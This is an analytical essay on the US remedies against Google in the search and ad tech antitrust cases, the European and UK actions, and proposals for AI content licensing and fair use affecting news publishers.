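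Montoya did better on data sharing. Coniglio warned that it would let rivals reverse-engineer Google's search engine, leaving Google less reason to improve it and rivals less reason to do their own work. He also thought the proposals had too few limits to protect users' privacy. Mehta ordered sharing anyway, because he considered the scale Google had gained a result of its illegal conduct. ITIF objects that he should have separated this from the scale Google earned with a good product. That is fair in principle, but Montoya had already said how hard it would be to identify exactly when the monopoly began. If courts insisted on a precise split, they could hardly ever order a monopolist to share data.

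Mehta's decision not to ban payments is harder to defend. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that his remedies don't meaningfully address the conduct at the centre of the case. Mehta worried that a ban would hurt the companies receiving the money. That is a real concern for Mozilla, which gets most of its revenue from Google, but as Vaheesan says, Apple and Samsung would manage. Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition failed to recover.

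### How Google's ad auctions worked

The ad tech case concerns the sale of advertising space on web pages. When someone opens a page, the publisher's ad server decides which advertisement fills each space. To find buyers, it contacts ad exchanges, which collect bids from advertisers and hold an auction in milliseconds. Google owned the leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and the leading exchange, AdX. It also ran AdWords, the tool through which its largest group of advertisers bought space. Google therefore worked for both publishers and many of the advertisers while running the exchange where they traded.

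Montoya explains in *DOJ vs Google* (2025) how Google linked these products after it bought DoubleClick in 2008. Advertisers using AdWords could reach publishers only through AdX, and publishers had to use DFP to receive AdX's bids. A publisher that switched to another ad server would lose much of its advertising demand. This let Google keep AdX's fee at 20% for more than a decade, even though its executives knew it was extracting "irrationally high rents".

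Google also used a practice called Last Look, which let AdX see the best offer from rival exchanges before it bid. In the example auction below, which leaves out fees, a rival exchange has offered $2.00 for a thousand views of an advertisement.

| Most that AdX's advertiser will pay | AdX bids without seeing the rival offer | AdX has a last look |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | AdX bids $2.60 and wins. The publisher gets $2.60. | AdX wins at $2.01. The publisher gets $2.01. |
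| $2.10 | AdX bids $1.80 and loses. The publisher gets $2.00. | AdX wins at $2.01. The publisher gets $2.01. |

With the $3.00 advertiser, the last look costs the publisher 59 cents. With the $2.10 advertiser, the publisher gains a cent but the rival exchange loses a sale it would have won. If that happens often enough, advertisers have less reason to use the rival, and the publisher eventually has fewer bids to choose from.

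Until 2019, publishers could protect themselves by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Google then stopped them with its Unified Pricing Rules, which it withdrew only in December 2025.

On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. According to PPC Land (2026), she condemned five practices, including Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules. She rejected a separate claim about advertiser networks. She also did not find Google's purchase of DoubleClick anticompetitive, which made a forced sale harder to win because courts order sales most readily to undo illegal acquisitions.

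### The argument for selling AdX

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish the code that picks the winning advertisement in DFP, so that publishers and other companies could run that step themselves. If Google's conduct had not improved within about four years, it might have had to sell the rest of DFP. The department wanted Google to set aside half of its revenue from the two products, partly to help publishers switch. Montoya estimated this at $15 billion for one year. That is probably far too high, because she took half of a $30 billion revenue line that also includes advertising in mobile apps, and most of that money goes to publishers.

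After the September 2025 hearings, Montoya argued in *Google Ad Tech* that a sale was feasible and urgent. Goranka Bjedov, a former Google engineer, had set out the technical steps, and Google's internal analysis had reached similar conclusions. PPC Land reports estimates of about two years for publishing the auction code and 18 months for the tools to move publishers' data. Stephanie Layser, a former News Corp executive now at Amazon Web Services, told Brinkema that conduct rules would only encourage Google to find new abuses that nobody could detect. Google controlled the algorithms and transaction records, so outsiders could not check why an advertisement had sold at a given price.

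Montoya described the technical experts, publishers and ad tech companies as unanimous, but Google called experts of its own. Several of the witnesses she cited also had a stake in the outcome. Rajeev Goel, for example, runs PubMatic, a rival exchange that was suing Google for damages. Google's internal documents are more persuasive because they show that the company had studied shutting down AdX and publishing DFP's auction code before the government asked for anything similar.

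### Why Brinkema refused

Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals on 2 September 2026 and released her 106-page opinion two weeks later. Montoya analysed it on 20 September in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). By Montoya's account, Brinkema thought that a break-up would be too complex and too much work for Google, and that data sharing and rules on working with rivals could achieve the same result. Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts don't order sales in cases of unlawful tying, and criticised the government for not having a buyer ready.

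The point about tying is stronger than Montoya allows, but it isn't decisive, because Brinkema had also found illegal monopolisation. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* recites her finding that Google unlawfully acquired and maintained its monopoly power. In the search case, by contrast, Google's original monopoly was lawful. The criticism about the buyer seems weak, because interested companies had testified and, as Montoya says, they could hardly commit to buying the business before examining it.

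Brinkema also held that courts don't break up companies just to be certain they won't offend again. Montoya replies that Google had repeatedly replaced one abusive policy with another and had violated remedies ordered by foreign authorities. Google's move from Last Look to the Unified Pricing Rules supports her, because a regulator that had banned only Last Look would have had to start again with the new rules.

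Brinkema's opinion also discussed AI, which she wrote could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. Montoya sees the same mistake here as in Mehta's decision, but the two judges made different points. Mehta thought chatbots might compete with Google's search engine, while Brinkema thought AI might shrink the market in which AdX operates. There is some evidence for Brinkema's view. Quarterly revenue from the business line that includes Google's ad tech fell 4% in the year to early 2026, to $6.97 billion, which PPC Land attributes to changes in web traffic. But a shrinking market can still have a monopolist, and publishers need a fair price for each advertisement even more when they have fewer readers.

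Brinkema's rules require AdX to send live bids to rival ad servers and DFP to treat other exchanges as it treats AdX. AdWords may not favour Google's own products unless that serves an advertiser's goals. Montoya calls the rules a good first step, though she notes that most were uncontroversial and that Google had proposed some of them. She objects that Brinkema rejected nearly all the protections against retaliation and exempted DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers. The rules will last six years. Montoya says the government had asked for fifteen, but her own 2025 dispatch and PPC Land both say it asked for ten.

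### Appeals and the European case

Both sides have appealed in the search case. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Government enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states say that without a ban on paying for defaults, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

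The ad tech case is at an earlier stage. Brinkema gave the parties until 2 October to submit a proposed final judgment. On 20 October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* still described the judgment's terms as planned, with most rules due to start 60 days after the court enters it. The Justice Department praised the remedies but left open an appeal over the judge's refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has said since 2025 that it will appeal the finding that it broke the law.

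Publishers may get money before the market becomes more competitive. A New York federal court ruled in October 2025 that companies suing Google for damages there don't have to prove its conduct again, only that it harmed them and by how much. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are now opposing Google's attempt to pause their trial during its appeal.

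The European Commission could still order a sale. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad tech services and told it to end its conflicts of interest. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the Commission said only selling part of the business would fix the problem. However, it let Google propose a solution first. Google refused to sell anything, offered changes to its products instead, and in January 2026 asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

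Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) reported that, a year after the fine, the Commission had still not decided on a break-up and Brinkema's ruling had created a new obstacle. Her decision doesn't bind European regulators, but Kirkwood (2026) asks in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* whether an EU-only remedy would be technically and legally feasible. AdX connects advertisers and publishers across borders, so Google would have to sell the whole exchange or split off a European one. The Commission distrusts conduct rules for the same reason Layser gave Brinkema, which is that Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects.

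## AI and the market for news, 2023 to 2026

In their 2023 report, Lynn, von Thun and Montoya listed unpaid creative work and the decline of news among AI's harms, and asked governments to enforce copyright strictly against the largest platforms. The worry about news began with advertising. In a submission for a hearing on AI and journalism, the Center for Journalism & Liberty (2024) wrote that large platforms compete with publishers for readers' attention while controlling the ad tech publishers depend on. Generative AI added a new problem, because platforms could now use a publisher's article to answer questions without sending anyone to read it.

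Montoya returned to the subject with Radsch in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), a study of content licensing, in which AI companies pay to use published work for training models or for retrieval, where a system fetches current web pages to write an answer. They drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. They also used traffic data from TollBit, a start-up that helps publishers charge crawlers, the bots that collect web pages for AI companies. Radsch has done most of the public speaking about the report, and several of the claims below are hers alone.

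### Who gets paid

Radsch and Montoya divide the market into three tiers: direct deals between AI companies and large publishers, intermediaries that sell access to many publishers' work, and most publishers, which get nothing.

*Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that OpenAI has direct deals with about 35 publishers. News Corp's is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, and People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times about $20 million a year, and Thomson Reuters has reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue. If that last figure covers one year, the four total about $120 million a year. Radsch cites industry estimates that publishers lose $2 billion a year in advertising revenue because of falling traffic. The gap is large, although the real licensing total is higher because most deals are confidential,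 and the loss estimate comes from an industry seeking payment. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

Intermediaries such as TollBit, ScalePost and ProRata show publishers which bots visit their sites, block bots that don't pay, and collect fees from the rest. Some charge for each page a bot collects, while others pay publishers when their work contributes to an answer. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch says TollBit takes no cut from publishers and ProRata takes 50%. She compares cuts of 30% or more to those of the Apple and Google app stores. The comparison is a little unfair to ProRata, which runs its own answer engine and plans to share the advertising revenue, whereas an app store takes a cut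 of other companies' products.

Charging for access only works if bots that don't pay stay out. Publishers say which bots may visit their sites in a file called robots.txt, but a bot can ignore it. The institute says the rate at which AI bots bypass such voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months.

Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, Indigenous media and most publishers outside English are mostly absent from the market. They rarely have lawyers who can negotiate with OpenAI, and OpenAI has little reason to negotiate with thousands of them. Denmark may offer a way around this. Radsch says a collective representing 99% of the country's publishers has signed up with ProRata.

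### Readers who never arrive

Licensing deals haven't protected publishers' traffic. During 2025, the click-through rate from AI services fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with direct deals, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for publishers without them. Radsch wrote in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated". That is an overstatement, since the rate for publishers with deals was still almost five times the rate for those without. The comparison also doesn't prove that deals ever raised click-through, because the publishers that get them are mostly well-known brands whose links people may prefer anyway.

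These figures come from TollBit, which has a commercial interest in them. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* (2025) names TollBit and the internet company Cloudflare as pioneers of charging bots for access. Estimates of how much traffic AI services send also differ. Radsch and Montoya put it at 0.04% of publishers' outside referrals, while TollBit (2026) puts it at 0.12%, against 80.5% for Google. On either estimate, losing all referrals from AI services would barely reduce a newspaper's traffic, so the fall in click-through can't explain much of the industry's losses.

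A crawl ratio is the number of pages a company collects for each visitor it sends back. The report gives ratios of about 1,700 for OpenAI, 369 for Perplexity and 73,000 for Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI's bots collect 170,000 pages from a regional newspaper's site in a month. At 1,700 to one, the newspaper gets 100 visitors. If each views two pages, and advertising earns $20 per thousand page views, the newspaper earns $4. Radsch puts Google's ratio at 13 to 16. At 15 to one, the same crawling would bring about 11,300 visitors, worth roughly $450. TollBit says that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per thousand pages, so an AI developer might pay one $3,825 to collect the same 170,000 pages.

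The ratios also have limits. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* traces the OpenAI and Anthropic figures to Cloudflare, which also sells a way to charge bots. Tsai writes in *Cloudflare Creates AI Crawler Tollbooth* that similar Cloudflare figures from June 2025 missed visits from the AI companies' apps. A high ratio also doesn't measure lost readers, because a bot gathering training data collects pages that no reader has asked about.

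The better evidence of harm concerns Google's AI Overviews. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers* reviews the research. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan found that AI Overviews cut daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found no clear loss for news publishers after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but found declines after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Another study, however, found that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit. ICLE has doubts about antitrust action but accepts that the feature seems to take readers from publishers.

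### The double bind

Radsch and Montoya argue that publishers losing readers need licensing income, but a growing share of the licensing market belongs to the companies whose AI products took those readers. Microsoft, for example, has opened a marketplace for publishers' content, where it is also a buyer because it needs content for Copilot, its AI assistant. Google had a similar dual role in ad tech. Radsch adds that start-ups may struggle to raise money once such a company enters the market, or may sell themselves to one.

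The argument fits some companies better than others. Microsoft has always sent publishers far less search traffic than Google, so it had less traffic to take away. Radsch also counts Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of web traffic, among the big technology companies entering the market. Cloudflare could become a powerful gatekeeper, but it has no search engine or chatbot that competes with newspapers. Google has taken the most readers from publishers, and its power over them comes mainly from search. A publisher had to let Google's crawler read its pages to appear in search results, and Google could then use the same pages in AI Overviews.

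Radsch and Montoya also warn that AI companies are destroying the supply of reporting their own products need, and that AI answers will get worse as a result. This looks weak as a general prediction, because models have improved greatly while publishers were closing off their sites. It is more plausible for local news, because a model can't retrieve an account of a council meeting that nobody covered.

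### How a statutory licence would work

The report makes five proposals. A statutory licence would require AI companies to pay every publisher whose work they use, on standard terms. Publishers could bargain as a group. AI companies would have to disclose deal terms, prices and how they use data. They would also have to identify their bots and trace which sources an answer relied on, so that those sources could be paid. Payment schemes would have to include local, independent and non-English media.

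The institute says collective bargaining has proved effective in Australia and Canada. Canada is a mixed example, though, because Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in 2023 to avoid paying publishers.

*Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) describes how a statutory licence might set and share payments. A public authority or collecting society would offer every AI developer the same blanket licence. A rate-setting body would review the fee periodically, as the US Copyright Royalty Board does for music, and collecting societies would distribute the money. If the fee were 1% of revenue, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $200 million, and one with $5 million would pay $50,000. If the collecting societies shared out the $200 million according to how often AI systems retrieved each publisher's pages,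 a local paper with one in 100,000 retrievals would get $2,000. That wouldn't pay for a reporter, so the rules on including local media would have to do more than make small papers eligible.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, doubts that licensing can ever cover training. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), he calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that Meta used to train Llama 3. Any single work adds almost nothing to a collection that size, so negotiating for it isn't worth the cost. He also rejects collective licensing, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer. The money would go mostly to large publishers that already have deals.

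A statutory licence would cover every work at once and so avoid the cost of negotiating, but it wouldn't solve the tracing problem. Retrieval is easier to trace because an AI company can log the pages it fetches, and Sag accepts that the case for licensing it is plausible. Radsch and Montoya object to paying for retrieval alone, since retrieval is useless without a model trained on publishers' work. They are right about that, but a collecting society would still need a way to divide the training money. Fagan (2026) would require a licence only where content has demonstrable value for AI training, its owners would rationally withdraw it without payment, and private bargaining fails. Specialised news archives might meet those conditions, but most web pages in a training set would not.

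Paid licences could also make the AI industry more concentrated, which would conflict with the aims of an antimonopoly institute. A start-up can't afford the $50 million a year that OpenAI can pay for News Corp's work. Peukert sees a statutory licence as the solution because it would give every developer the same terms. In ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, Kristelia García also recommends compulsory licences to lower barriers for small AI companies.

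A statutory licence would be better for start-ups than private deals, provided the fee rises with revenue, but it would still leave them worse off than if the courts let everyone train for free. Radsch, speaking for herself, has suggested size thresholds that would put heavier duties on the largest companies, which would help. But she prefers a system that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. The publishers with the most valuable archives would have the strongest reason to leave, and only the richest AI companies could then afford their work. Radsch would restrict exclusive deals, but a high price can shut out a start-up as effectively as an exclusive contract. The licence would protect small developers much better if publishers couldn't leave it.

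### Britain's rules for Google

Statutory licensing in the United States would need an act of Congress. Britain has already given publishers a right to refuse. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA published its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) on 3 June.

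Under these rules, a publisher can stay in ordinary search results while keeping its work out of AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and the Gemini assistant. It can also stop Google from using its work for training or for fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with a smaller set of data. The CMA added fine-tuning after a consultation. Google must credit publishers with clear links and must not punish those that opt out, for example by ranking them lower. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*, Google expects to rely on an existing control, Google-Extended, for training, so the new controls over search matter most.

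The CMA (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages as well as whole directories. Radsch (2026), in *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, placed the later deadline nine months after December, but the CMA counts the nine months from its June notice.

Montoya welcomed the decision and said "the challenge now is enforcement", according to the Open Markets Institute's *UK Publisher Protections a First in Holding Google Accountable*. In her view, dominant companies rarely change without sustained oversight, and regulators should look for real benefits to publishers, "not merely procedural compliance". She said publishers shouldn't have to wait until 2027 to learn whether the rules work. They will probably have to wait that long, since the main duties began only this month and Google reports on its compliance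 every six months.

She has good reason to worry, because a newspaper that opts out and then falls in the rankings can't easily tell whether Google has punished it or merely changed its ranking system. The rules are behavioural remedies and have the same weakness that Montoya saw in the ad tech case.

They also don't require Google to pay anyone, as Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* points out. The CMA expects that the right to refuse will help publishers negotiate, but it may not help a single newspaper much, because Google can summarise another paper's story about the same event. Zhao and Berman's research suggests that sites blocking AI crawlers may also lose traffic. The right would be more useful if publishers could refuse together, which is an argument for the report's proposal on collective bargaining.

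ICLE thinks competition authorities are dealing with the wrong problem, because AI Overviews are a new product feature with no inherent competition problem and copyright law should decide whether Google has to pay. It argues that a small AI company's summaries could lose publishers just as many readers, yet competition law could do nothing about them. This is a good argument against expecting competition law to guarantee publishers an income. But a publisher can block a small company's bot and lose little, while a publisher that refused AI Overviews used to risk its place in Google Search. Google's market power created that difference, so competition law seems a reasonable way to address it. ICLE itself worries that AI Overviews may divert users from rival AI assistants that have no search engine to promote them.

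Other authorities are still investigating. The European Commission opened a case in December 2025 on whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get. In April 2026 Brazil's competition authority voted unanimously to deepen its own inquiry, as Radsch's centre had urged. In an earlier phase, the authority's economists had found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took from them, but that phase was mainly about short search snippets.

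### Fair use in American courts

How much American publishers can demand depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025 two California judges found that AI training was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware had ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool was not fair use. The Third Circuit appeals court also ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Both courts distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI is fair use.

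The New York Times' case against OpenAI may bring an answer closer. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that ChatGPT's answers compete with its journalism, and says the California plaintiffs didn't show such competition with their own work. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that its answers don't replace the Times' articles. On 1 September the US Justice Department backed OpenAI. It argued that licensing costs would leave the largest companies with an oligopoly on training, The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026) reports. Its filing covers all the lawsuits consolidated with the Times' case, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026).

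Radsch argues that the new licensing market should help publishers in court, because it proves that they lose sales to unlicensed copying. The California judges refused to count lost training fees in this way. The argument may be stronger for retrieval, where an AI answer can replace the article it draws on. Radsch and Montoya also suggest that copyright claims needn't end with the original training, because an AI system uses the trained model again each time it answers. No court has yet accepted that theory.

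Montoya's centre has supported stronger copyright in several places this year. The Open Markets Institute lists submissions asking the European Commission for consent-based AI training and a coalition letter opposing a copyright exemption for AI companies in Australia. It also joined a brief in *X.AI v. Bonta* defending California's law on disclosing training data, which it says could help identify copyright problems and market concentration. Consent and statutory licensing are hard to combine, because a compulsory licence takes away a publisher's right to refuse. Radsch would require consent until lawmakers create a statutory licence, then let publishers opt out of it.
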